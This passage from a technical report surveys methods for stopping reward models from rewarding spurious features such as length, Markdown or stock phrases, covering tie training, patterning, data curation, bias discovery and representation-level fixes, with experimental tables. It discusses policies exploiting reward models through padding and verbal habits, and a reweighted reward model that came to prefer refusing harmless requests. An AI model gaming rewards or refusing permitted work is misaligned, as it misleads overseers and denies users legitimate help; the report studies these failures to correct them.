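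Ties that vary only length would push some weight onto a correlated feature such as confidence, much as Lamparth and colleagues warn that a length penalty can. Moya and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out. It bounds the spurious weights taken together, and it needs a further condition on how the ties interact with the existing correlations. When spurious features vary equally and independently of one another, the share of the original spurious weight that survives is at most

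αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s)

where α is the share of ordinary pairs, λ their mean squared spurious gap, and s the mean squared gap in ties. With one spurious feature, three-quarters ordinary pairs, λ = 1 and s = 9, the bound is 25%, and the surviving share in the example was 20%.

### From linear models to hotel recommendations

Moya and colleagues first tested the theory in linear models with five core and five spurious features. The learned spurious weights matched the equation as long as margins stayed small, and ties reduced these weights by about the predicted factor. In a separate test, they reversed the spurious correlation after training. Accuracy on the reversed pairs levelled off just below 50%, even with 50,000 training pairs. Ties also moved the core weights most of the way towards the values learned when the spurious features were removed.

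The researchers generated core and spurious features from a hidden quality score, then mixed them through a fixed random network so that the reward model's inputs did not separate the two kinds. After training on ordinary pairs, the reward model was about 70 percentage points more accurate when spurious features favoured the better option than when they opposed it. Its accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties, or pairs of equal quality, made up a quarter of the data, the gap narrowed to about 45 points and accuracy under reversal rose to about 70%. Ties helped only in the larger training sets, where too little data was no longer the main source of error.

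The language model experiment used a synthetic task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, chose between two hotels for a user. A hotel's value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven spurious details, including street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on value but correlated with it almost perfectly in the 5,000 training pairs. Ties, which were pairs of hotels with nearly equal value, made up 30% of the enlarged training set. In "informative" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, got the most attractive spurious details and the other got the least attractive. In uninformative ties, the spurious details matched the small remaining difference in value.

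| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |
| With informative ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

Informative ties did not reduce ordinary accuracy here, and they recovered most of the accuracy lost under reversal. Both kinds of tie added the same number of pairs, so extra data alone does not explain the gain. In further runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under reversal by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making them 50%.

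The model in the bottom row did worst when the correlation disappeared, which is odd. A model that did not depend on the spurious details would be about equally accurate on all three tests, and one that still gave them some positive weight would do worst when the correlation reversed. The model must still depend on the spurious details to some extent, and accuracy under reversal alone understates how much.

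### Which ties are worth adding

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask how to get the same benefit from fewer ties. Ties differ in usefulness because the average push from a tie depends on its margin m under the current model:

push on the spurious weights = (β/2) × tanh(m/2) × d

where d is the tie's spurious gap and tanh is an S-shaped function that is zero at zero and levels off at 1. If the policy already gives both responses the same reward, m is zero, the two possible labels pull equally hard in opposite directions, and the tie teaches nothing. The factor tanh(m/2) is 0.46 at a margin of 1 and 0.96 at a margin of 4.

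The method works in four steps:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs alone.
2. Build a pool of candidate ties by taking winning responses and changing their known spurious features.
3. Score every candidate with the trained model and keep the highest-scoring ones.
4. Label the chosen ties at random, and train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and these ties together.

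The more thorough method scores ties by influence. Spurious features contribute part of the winner's lead in each ordinary pair, and the spurious energy is the average of that part squared. A tie's influence is the predicted fall in this energy when training includes the tie with a small weight. It combines the push with an estimate of how the model's weights will move in response, since the ordinary pairs constrain some changes more than others. Some ties have negative influence and would increase the model's reliance on spurious features. When the total weight of the added ties is small, their influences add up, so the best set of a given size consists of the ties with the largest influence. This rule fails for larger sets because training on one tie shrinks the margins of similar ties.

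Computing influence requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature. Ranking ties by the size of their margin takes less computation, because it needs only the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to each response. Moya and colleagues prove that this ranking is the best available from margins alone if the ties' spurious gaps follow a bell curve with the same pattern of variation as the gaps in ordinary pairs.

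The two rankings performed about equally in most tests. The researchers reused the hotel task with a weaker correlation and added a task based on real safety data, in which the safe response always wins and usually contains more blue-diamond emojis. The table compares accuracy after the correlation reverses for ties chosen by margin and ties chosen at random.

| Setting | Ties in the pool | Ties chosen by margin | Random ties they matched or beat |
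|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 500 | 100 | about 300 |
| Neural network | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Hotels | 2,000 | 300 | 750 |
| Emojis | 2,000 | 500 | 750 |

On hotels, the model trained without ties got 30.5% of the reversed pairs right. Accuracy rose to 74.6% with 500 random ties, 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by margin, and 95.3% with the whole pool. The gains on emojis were smaller, with 59.3% for 500 random ties, 68.4% for 500 chosen by margin, and 75.5% for the whole pool. Choosing ties by margin also did better than random choice in a single run on a larger model, Qwen3-4B, where 500 ties gave 62.6% on hotels when chosen by margin and 27.2% when chosen at random.

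A model can do well under reversal by learning to prefer the opposite of the old shortcut, as the first hotel experiment suggested. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore includes a test in which the spurious features carry no information, so a shortcut in either direction only adds noise. The next table compares the improvement on that test with the loss in ordinary accuracy, using all the ties in each pool.

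| Setting | Uninformative spurious features: no ties | All ties | Ordinary accuracy: no ties | All ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 71.0% | 81.1% | 86.0% | 84.2% |
| Hotels | 73.4% | 95.8% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Emojis | 71.1% | 84.0% | 96.1% | 92.6% |

The neural network's ordinary accuracy also fell slightly, from 83.7% to 82.8%. A small loss is to be expected when the core features do not fully determine the winner. In the linear data, for instance, the core features are noisy measurements of a hidden quality, and the spurious features help predict which response won.

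With the full pool of ties, restarting from the original model worked better than continuing to train the model from step 1. Continued training helped more when there were few ties, but the full pool raised its accuracy on reversed hotel pairs only to 80.2%. Although accuracy improved, the continued model scored hotels of equal value even further apart. Its average squared margin on held-out ties rose from 27.4 to 32.8, compared with 0.48 after a fresh start.

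Selection reduces the number of ties in training, but the researchers still had to build and score the whole pool. That took little effort because a program swapped only the spurious details. With natural data, a large margin might reflect a real difference in quality between the two responses. Ranking by margin would then fill the training set with the pairs most badly mislabeled as ties. People could check the selected ties before training, which would take less work than checking the full pool.

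### Who decides that two responses are equal?

Tie training needs someone who can tell when two responses are equally good, and a developer with a reliable judge of quality would already have less of a problem. If annotators can see only how good a response looks, they will call two equally convincing responses a tie even when one contains a hidden error. The core feature then differs between the responses while the spurious feature does not, which is the reverse of what the method requires. If these ties add 3 to the core feature's diagonal entry in the first example, the core weight falls from 0.080 to 0.016, the spurious weight rises from 0.040 to 0.072, and the reward model scores mostly appearance.

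The researchers accept that training on ties cannot make a model better than the best available judge, but they argue that developers often have judges of different quality and can use the better one only occasionally. An expert who spends an hour checking sources cannot label a whole dataset, but could pick out a smaller number of equally good pairs. The responses in each pair will still differ in how they strike a hurried reader, so training on them reduces the weight the model gives to first impressions. It does not reduce the weight on features that also fool the expert. The researchers aim the method at models that learn the wrong thing from correct labels, and claim less for it when the labels are wrong.

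Real pairs are also only nearly equal in quality. Moya and colleagues tested this in linear models by letting the core features differ slightly within ties, with a mean squared gap of 0.1 compared with 5 for the spurious features. The spurious weights still fell sharply. At the same proportions, the ties in the first example would give weights of 0.090 and 0.009 instead of 0.096 and 0.008. The hotel ties were approximate too. Moya and colleagues note that it is still unknown how much inequality the method can tolerate in general.

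When two responses are nearly equal, the researchers favor choosing the label by coin flip over finding out which response is slightly better, because spurious features are most likely to distort that close judgement. An annotator who is torn between two responses may lean towards the longer one, and those labels would strengthen the bias, whereas random labels would not favor longer responses.

Another option is to collect pairs in which the better response has less of the spurious feature. Each of these pairs corrects the feature's weight more strongly than a tie does, but someone has to identify the feature first, and too many such pairs teach the model to penalize it. This seems to have happened to the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues trained to reject list formatting. Ties, by contrast, stop changing the weight once the model scores the two responses equally.

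In principle, training on ties can also reduce a reward model's reliance on spurious features that nobody has identified, provided that the tied responses differ in them. This would be the method's main advantage over length penalties and other targeted corrections. Developers could get such ties by letting annotators mark pairs as equally good, or by asking a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality and then checking the result. The experiments do not test this advantage, because in both papers the researchers knew the spurious features and built the language-model ties to vary them. RRM's borrowed ties do not require this knowledge, but the theory does not cover them because answers to different questions also differ in core features.

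### Beyond small margins and familiar tasks

Ideally, a developer could collect ties on tasks where quality is easy to judge, and the benefit would carry over to tasks where quality is hard to judge. The researchers acknowledge that this transfer is uncertain. The hotel ties varied the same seven details that the tests later reversed, and the emoji ties varied the same emojis as the tests. So neither result shows that a model trained to ignore confident wording in trivia answers would also ignore it in legal advice.

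The theorems apply only to training that moves the weights slightly. In one linear simulation, margins grew past 1 during training and the spurious weights ended above the predicted values. In another simulation with large margins, correcting for the flattening of the logistic curve restored the match between predicted and observed weights. Moya and colleagues regard the theory as a guide to designing the intervention outside this range. They point out that the neural networks and language models followed the same pattern without meeting the assumptions, which supports the method more than the formulas.

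Both papers also leave reward hacking mostly untested. Apart from a toy problem with five possible answers, they measure accuracy on fixed pairs and do not train a policy to maximise a reward learned with ties. Ties shrink the weight on a spurious feature but do not necessarily remove it. In the first example, a policy could originally make up for one lost unit of accuracy with two units of length, and after tie training it would need twelve. The policy would still gain from padding that lost less than one unit of accuracy for every twelve units of length added.

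## Reweighting the preference data a reward model already has

Tie training requires someone to build and check new pairs. But an ordinary preference dataset already contains some pairs in which the better response is the plainer one, and training could give those pairs more weight. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues do this for a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Their method, patterning, calculates a separate weight for every training pair.

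*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) introduced the method on small networks. In one experiment, which resembles CoinRun, networks learned to classify strings of brackets. Two rules classified every training string correctly. One requires the brackets to nest properly, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Reweighting the training strings changed how many networks learned each rule.

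### How much one pair matters

Patterning relies on susceptibility, the rate at which a benchmark loss changes when training gives one preference pair more weight and the others slightly less.

Retraining the reward model once for each of some 75,000 pairs would take far too long, so Wang and colleagues estimate every susceptibility from a single trained model. They keep training it with added random noise and a pull back towards its original weights, and record 400 nearby versions along the way. For each version, they measure the loss on the training pairs and on the benchmark. Then

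susceptibility of benchmark loss φ to pair j = −Cov(φ, ℓⱼ − L)

where ℓⱼ is a version's loss on pair j, L is its average loss on all training pairs, and Cov is the covariance across versions, which is positive when two quantities rise and fall together.

Suppose there are only two versions, equally probable. The first has a benchmark loss of 0.9, and its loss on pair j is 0.1 below the average of the two versions. The second has a benchmark loss of 1.1, and its loss on pair j is 0.1 above that average. The covariance is 0.01, so the susceptibility is −0.01. It is negative because extra weight on pair j makes the first version, which has the lower benchmark loss, more probable. If that version's probability rose from 50% to 60%, the expected benchmark loss would fall from 1 to 0.98.

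The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Train a reward model on the ordinary data.
2. Sample nearby versions of it and measure their losses.
3. Arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with one row for each benchmark loss and one column for each training pair.
4. Choose a target dμ, a list of desired changes in the benchmark losses. To reduce style bias, the target raises the loss on RM-Bench's Easy split, where the correct response has the richer style, and lowers it on the Hard split, where the incorrect one does.
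5. Invert the matrix to get the weights: weight of pair j = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)ⱼ. The constant α sets the strength, and χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest set of weight changes that would produce the target if losses responded in proportion.
6. Train a new reward model on the same pairs with these weights.

A toy matrix with two losses and three pairs shows the inversion. The last two columns use α = 1 and omit a scale factor.

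| Pair | Effect on Easy loss | Effect on Hard loss | Weight for target (1, −1) | Weight for target (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: longer response won | −1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B: shorter response won | 2 | −1 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| C: equal length | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.67 |

For the first target, A loses a third of its weight and B gains a third. The Easy loss changes by (−1)(−1/3) + 2(1/3) = 1, and the Hard loss by 2(−1/3) + (−1)(1/3) = −1. The second target is the same improvement on Hard with a larger deterioration on Easy. Pair C helps on both splits but now loses weight, because the target includes a higher loss on Easy.

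At a strength of α = 4, pair A's weight for the first target would be −0.33. When a weight is negative, Wang and colleagues swap the pair's labels and use the positive value, here 0.33. This is only a rough substitute. If the reward model already scores the original winner higher by f, the swapped pair produces a gradient e^f times as large as the negative weight would, or about 20 times as large when f = 3.

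Reweighting cannot add information that the dataset lacks, so patterning would not help in the opening example, where accuracy and length always rise together. Patterning needs at least some pairs in which one feature rises without the other.

### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from the open dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference. Their simpler target had three losses, one each for the Easy, Normal and Hard splits, with desired changes of 2, −1 and −2. A finer target had fifteen, one for each split of each prompt type (chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt). The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark with its own prompts.

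| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three-loss target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The three-loss target raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 1.4. The fifteen-loss target gained 10.2 points on Hard and 1.7 overall, but lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2. *SteerRM* (2026), which suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model, reports a best gain of 13.2 points on Hard, but on a different model.

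A simpler method might have done nearly as well as patterning. The researchers also weighted pairs by length difference alone, with the weights scaled to match patterning's. Hard accuracy rose by 30.0 points, but Easy fell by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. The researchers acknowledge that they did not tune this baseline's strength. If its effects shrank in proportion to its strength, a third of the strength would give about +10 on Hard, −14 on Easy and −3 on RewardBench 2. Patterning's figures in the same run were +12.2, −13.6 and −1.5, which are better but not by a wide margin.

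### Is a lower Easy score a loss?

If training removed the style bias and changed nothing else, accuracy on Easy and Hard should both move towards accuracy on Normal, where the styles match. A fall in Easy from 87.6% to about 70% would then cost nothing, because the lost points came from the bias. The overall figures for the three-loss target fit this account fairly well, but the separate domains do not:

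| Domain | Easy, Normal, Hard before | Easy, Normal, Hard after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5, 73.2, 29.9 | 65.5, 74.3, 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0, 52.2, 29.1 | 73.2, 52.9, 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7, 60.6, 21.4 | 77.3, 58.4, 35.2 |
| Harmful requests | 99.1, 98.6, 96.9 | 92.8, 99.4, 99.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 96.3, 92.2, 74.9 | 52.2, 75.4, 89.1 |

In chat, the reward model no longer favours either style on average, so most of the drop in accuracy on Easy is a sign of success. Accuracy on both Easy and Hard remains lower than on Normal, which suggests that style still sways individual comparisons, sometimes towards the richer response and sometimes towards the plainer one. Accuracy on code hardly changed. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the bias reversed, and accuracy fell even when the styles matched, which is a real loss.

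Normal accuracy is the best measure of whether a reward model has become better at recognising correct answers, and overall it barely changed under either target. Patterning mainly changed how much style affected the reward model's scores.

### The pairs behind the safety failure

Because each weight belongs to a single preference pair, the researchers could look for the cause of the reversal. In that part of RM-Bench, a user asks something like how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is a helpful answer, and the incorrect one is a refusal, which is usually much shorter.

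They found 2,112 pairs in the training data in which a refusal lost to an answer more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter had negative weights, so retraining taught the reward model to prefer those refusals. Length explains only about 60% of the reduction, since other pairs in which the winning response was much longer had an average weight of 0.56.

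To test the diagnosis, Wang and colleagues set the 2,112 weights back to 1 and retrained. Easy accuracy on these requests then fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4. Correcting the weights of fewer than 3% of the pairs by hand gave a better result than the original three-loss target.

The fifteen-loss target avoided most of the problem without this correction, and the score fell by only 1.7 points. But it swapped the labels of 18.1% of pairs instead of 5.3%. It also reduced the weight of a large group of useful pairs from Magpie Ultra. In these pairs, the winner comes from a model trained to follow instructions and the loser from a model without that training, whose output is often garbled. Giving these pairs more weight would lower most of the benchmark losses, but it would lower the Easy losses most, so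 they lost weight for the same reason as pair C in the toy example. The reduction may explain some of the damage on RewardBench 2, though the researchers did not test this.

### Using the weights on other models

Sampling the 400 versions and measuring their losses took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips. To see whether other models could share the result, Wang and colleagues trained three of them with the weights from Gemma 2 9B:

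| Model | Hard, three-loss | RewardBench 2, three-loss | Hard, fifteen-loss | RewardBench 2, fifteen-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

A developer could apparently calculate weights on a small model and use them for a larger one in the same family. On Llama, most of the benefit disappeared, but the fifteen-loss target did just as much damage on RewardBench 2. The weights therefore reflect both the data and how Gemma learns from it.

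### When one benchmark is both target and test

The same 1,327 RM-Bench prompts defined the target and measured the result, so some of the improvement could be specific to those prompts or to the way a language model rewrote their answers. Calculating the weights from half of the prompts and testing on the other half would have given a cleaner estimate.

RewardBench 2 is a partial check because the researchers consulted it when choosing the targets and strengths, so they describe it as a validation set. Its scores also depended heavily on that choice. Another setting from the same search gained 9.2 points on Hard and lost only 0.2 on RewardBench 2.

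The theory does not guarantee results at these strengths either, because susceptibilities predict the effect of small changes in weight and the changes here were large enough to reverse thousands of labels. Wang and colleagues treat the calculation as a guide to the direction of the change and rely on experiments to show that it works. They did not train a policy with any of the reward models and suggest defining future targets by a policy's behaviour instead of a benchmark.

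### Curating 40 million pairs

The usual alternative is to collect more data and discard the bad pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and kept 26 million, about 350 times as many as Wang and colleagues used.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels with the help of search engines, code execution and language models. The researchers trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models labelled these pairs using human-checked examples as a guide. After eight rounds, a second stage extended the process to the remaining millions of pairs without human help. It accepted pairs whose labels matched the current reward model's ranking and sent most of the others to language models.

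The best model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. Accuracy on Hard can evidently rise without falling on Easy if the reward model gets much better at recognising correct answers. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the Hard score to 93.5%. Training on the same 26 million pairs still left the bias in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which scored 90.3% on Easy and 54.8% on Hard.

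In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to an average benchmark score of about 71. Human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while those who used the full checking procedure, which let them find out which response was correct, added 3.2.

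Automatic filtering misses biases that the reward model shares with the original labels, because the two agree and the pair enters the dataset without another check. In the audit described earlier, the same 8-billion-parameter model favoured triple spaces and made-up details. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, so a high score on it doesn't show that a model is free of biases like these.

### Finding features that nobody has named

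Patterning needs a benchmark that exposes the bias, and someone must suspect the bias before building one. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) try to find candidate biases automatically. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false, such as "the response has more than 300 words". The programs run on the whole dataset. A statistical test keeps the patterns that occur with one label more often than chance would explain, and a second test on held-out examples must confirm the association.

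For text classifiers, the method then checks whether a trained model uses the pattern. A language model edits the pattern out of an example without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's prediction moves. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The BERT classifier relied on nine of them and the RoBERTa classifier on six. Neither showed clear reliance on the pattern with the strongest association, but that test had only 27 edited examples.

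Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the statistical stage to RewardBench 2. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of the stated outcome with and without the feature, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Feature of the response | More often | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
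| Safety | Refusal phrase, when the prompt involves personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |

None of the 95 candidates passed in the remaining part, which covers following precise instructions. The method may have missed something there because it cannot express features such as tone or topic as short programs.

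Ravuru and Srivastava present these findings as known reward-model biases, but they did not test a reward model on this dataset. The associations are in the benchmark's data, and some run against the usual bias. Reward models tend to favour long answers, but long answers in the Focus part are more often the rejected ones. A reward model that learned to penalise length could score higher there. RewardBench 2 is therefore an imperfect check on patterning, because such a gain could hide part of a loss elsewhere in the average.

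Programs of this kind could provide new targets for patterning. A developer could sort test pairs by whether a feature points to the better or the worse response and treat the two groups as Easy and Hard. Neither team reports trying this.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, start from the reward model instead. They train a language model to read two responses and propose which behaviours explain the gap in their scores. Another model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Training the explainer on explanations that passed raised its success rate from 25–40% to 38–48%, depending on the models.

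The researchers then pick out behaviours that seem unrelated to quality, write them into rejected responses and retrain the reward model. They report that this makes the model more robust on tests of reward hacking. These pairs carry the same risk of overcorrection as the ones that Bharadwaj and colleagues built, so the initial choice of behaviours matters a great deal. An apologetic refusal, for example, is a surface pattern with a very high odds ratio, but it is the right answer when a user asks for a stranger's home address.

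## Removing spurious features inside the reward model

Patterning and data curation change a reward model's training data. Other methods leave the preference pairs unchanged and change the model's internal representation of each response, the list of numbers used to compute its score.

A representation can contain a feature without the score depending on it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that screens job applications, which may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. Similarly, a reward model can represent an answer's length without giving longer answers a higher score for being long.

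### Penalising dependence on a named feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from an ideal called counterfactual invariance, under which a response's score would stay the same if only its spurious feature Z changed. Training on this directly would take counterfactual examples, which they consider very hard to produce. They settle for a weaker condition that follows from the ideal: over the whole dataset, the representation should be statistically independent of Z. The developer names Z, sorts the responses into bins by its value, and minimises

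loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + λ × (sum of MMD over all pairs of bins)

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, finds the function whose average differs most between two bins and squares the difference. If the only function allowed were the score itself, and short answers averaged 1 while long ones averaged 3, the discrepancy would be 4. In practice MMD uses more flexible functions, so it also detects differences in spread.

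Even a perfect reward model can incur this penalty. Suppose a stock phrase appears in the preferred response in 80% of pairs and in the rejected response in the other 20%. If a model ignores the phrase and scores every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0, its scores will average 0.8 for responses with the phrase and 0.2 for those without. A conditional version of the method avoids this problem by comparing preferred responses only with other preferred responses, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

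Wang and colleagues used these same proportions in a test with the phrase "Yes, you are right." They trained Llama-3 8B policies on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. The policy trained on an ordinary reward model used the phrase on 92.67% of prompts, compared with 62.64% for the unconditional penalty and 19.78% for the conditional one. But the paper defines the measure inconsistently, in one place counting a prompt if any of the 50 answers contains the phrase and in another only if all of them do. If all 50 must contain it, a policy that used the phrase in 97% of its answers would score only about 22%. The user's suggested answer in the prompt template was also correct, so the phrase was true and the test measures a verbal habit more than sycophancy.

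Another test used reviews edited so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table averages results over three concepts for each kind of review. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how much the concept shifts the predictions.

| Reviews | Accuracy: ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional | Bias: ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
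|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Films | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty reduced bias the most everywhere, but it lowered accuracy by 16 points on film reviews. Wang and colleagues leave the reason to future work. They also applied the method to length, where it gave better win rates than a simple length penalty, and to demographic terms. For demographic terms, the average measure of discrimination fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional version and to 0.058 with the unconditional one.

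### Splitting the representation in two

CausalRM, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, does not require a named feature. An encoder turns the representation h into two shorter lists: c, with 128 numbers, and n, with 512. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in c alone. The encoder minimises

loss = preference loss + λ₁ KL(c) + λ₂ KL(n) + λ₃ × reconstruction error − λ₄ × adversary's loss

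- The preference loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on the scores computed from c.
- The KL terms limit how much information c and n can carry. The encoder produces a bell curve for each number instead of a fixed value, and these terms pull every curve towards the same standard one.
- The reconstruction error is the squared distance between h and a copy rebuilt from c and n together, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away.
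- The adversary is a second scoring head that tries to pick the preferred response from n. Its own training lowers its loss, while the encoder's training raises it, so that n should end up useless for predicting preferences. An adversary reduced to guessing has a loss of 0.69.

None of these terms distinguishes a core feature from a spurious one. If length predicts the labels, the adversary can use it to predict them from n, so the encoder has to remove length from n. The reconstruction term favours keeping length in either n or c, so it pushes length into c, which determines the score. Only the KL term on c counters this, by removing information that contributes little to the predictions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the two kinds of factor can be separated.

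CausalRM did better in practice than this argument suggests. In the training data, a dialogue dataset, "Sure, here is the response:" was added before 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. In the test pairs, the phrase appeared at random. An ordinary reward model scored 59.2% on these pairs, 11.4 points lower than when trained on clean data. CausalRM scored 70.6%, a drop of 1.7 points. It also beat ODIN (66.7%) and the MMD penalty (67.1%), both of which explicitly targeted the phrase. CausalRM's accuracy was 67.3% without the adversary and 46.0% without either KL term, so limiting information through the KL terms seems to matter more than the adversary.

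The researchers also trained policies with each reward model. In mathematics, they could check the final answers:

| Reward model used to train the policy | Accuracy, same kind of problems | Accuracy, other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM (one limited list, no split) | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM (a different training objective) | 72.5% | 88.5% |
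| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM's lead over the best rival is small, but this result is an independent measure of quality after reinforcement learning, which most methods in this report lack. InfoRM's policy collapsed because it often stopped before giving a final answer in the required format. In dialogue, a language model preferred the CausalRM policy in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 12.1%.

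### What the data must contain

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows when a learner can recover the core factors behind a response. If a developer names a spurious variable, the learner can recover the largest set of factors independent of it, provided the variable affects the remaining factors strongly enough. If the variable is length, this set may leave out completeness, because longer responses tend to be more complete.

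Without a named variable, the proof relies on differences between annotators. Suppose one annotator's judgements depend on factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5. The learner can recover the factors they share, 3 and 4. The shared factors are the core factors only if every annotator uses all the core factors and no spurious factor influences everyone. If all annotators like confident answers, for example, the learner can't tell from their labels that confidence is spurious. The proof also assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a named variable.

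### Rebuilding the prompt from the answer

Another method, CARP, rewards answers for addressing the prompt, a property that the designers do want. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reason in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that a good answer should make it possible to infer what the user asked.

They first pass each answer through a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a representation as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. A common training loss is

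loss = ‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in the list)

The first part makes the copy accurate, and the second keeps most entries at zero. Another way to make the list sparse is to keep only the largest entries, in this case 192. Because so few entries are active at once, many of them respond to something a person can recognise, such as bold text.

A linear decoder then predicts the prompt's representation e from the answer's sparse list u. Lu and colleagues trained it on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, so that quirks of individual answers would tend to average out. The reconstruction error, s = ‖Lu + b − e‖², is low when the answer reflects the prompt. It enters the reward model's training as an extra term:

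loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ + k(s⁺ − s⁻))

Suppose annotators' choices imply a reward gap of 1 between two answers. If the preferred answer has the lower error, so that k(s⁺ − s⁻) = −0.5, the reward model must learn a gap of 1.5 to fit the label. If the preferred answer has the higher error by the same amount, a gap of 0.5 is enough. The trained reward model should therefore give additional reward for relevance.

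The error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It was lower for the preferred answer than for the rejected one 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the error adds something the labels lack. Since the error hardly identifies the better answer, most of the improvement has to come from weakening irrelevant preferences.

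With Gemma-2-9B-it, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%, slightly above RRM's 85.93%. Accuracy rose 7.0 points on reasoning and 5.5 on difficult chat questions, but fell 1.7 on ordinary chat and 1.5 on safety. The 2B model scored about a point below RRM. When the 9B models chose the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94%, and the raw win rate stayed the same.

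The method doesn't require a list of spurious features, but the theory assumes that they are independent of what the prompt asks for. Length often depends on the prompt, since a request for an essay calls for a long answer. Safety is a more serious problem because a refusal looks off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch off the extra term when the preferred answer has a much higher error than the rejected one, which happens in about 7% of pairs. They also warn that the method may reward answers that are on topic but false.

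### Switching off style features

*SteerRM* corrects a finished reward model without retraining it. The developer has to name the style in advance and produce examples that differ only in that style. For Markdown, the procedure is as follows:

1. A language model writes 500 answers with Markdown and a copy of each with the markup removed.
2. The reward model reads both versions, and publicly available sparse autoencoders convert its representations in the first ten layers into lists of 131,072 features each.
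3. Each feature gets a score that is high if it is much more active in the Markdown version and if this difference varies little from pair to pair.
4. From then on, whenever the reward model scores a response, the method sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero and rebuilds the representation from the rest.

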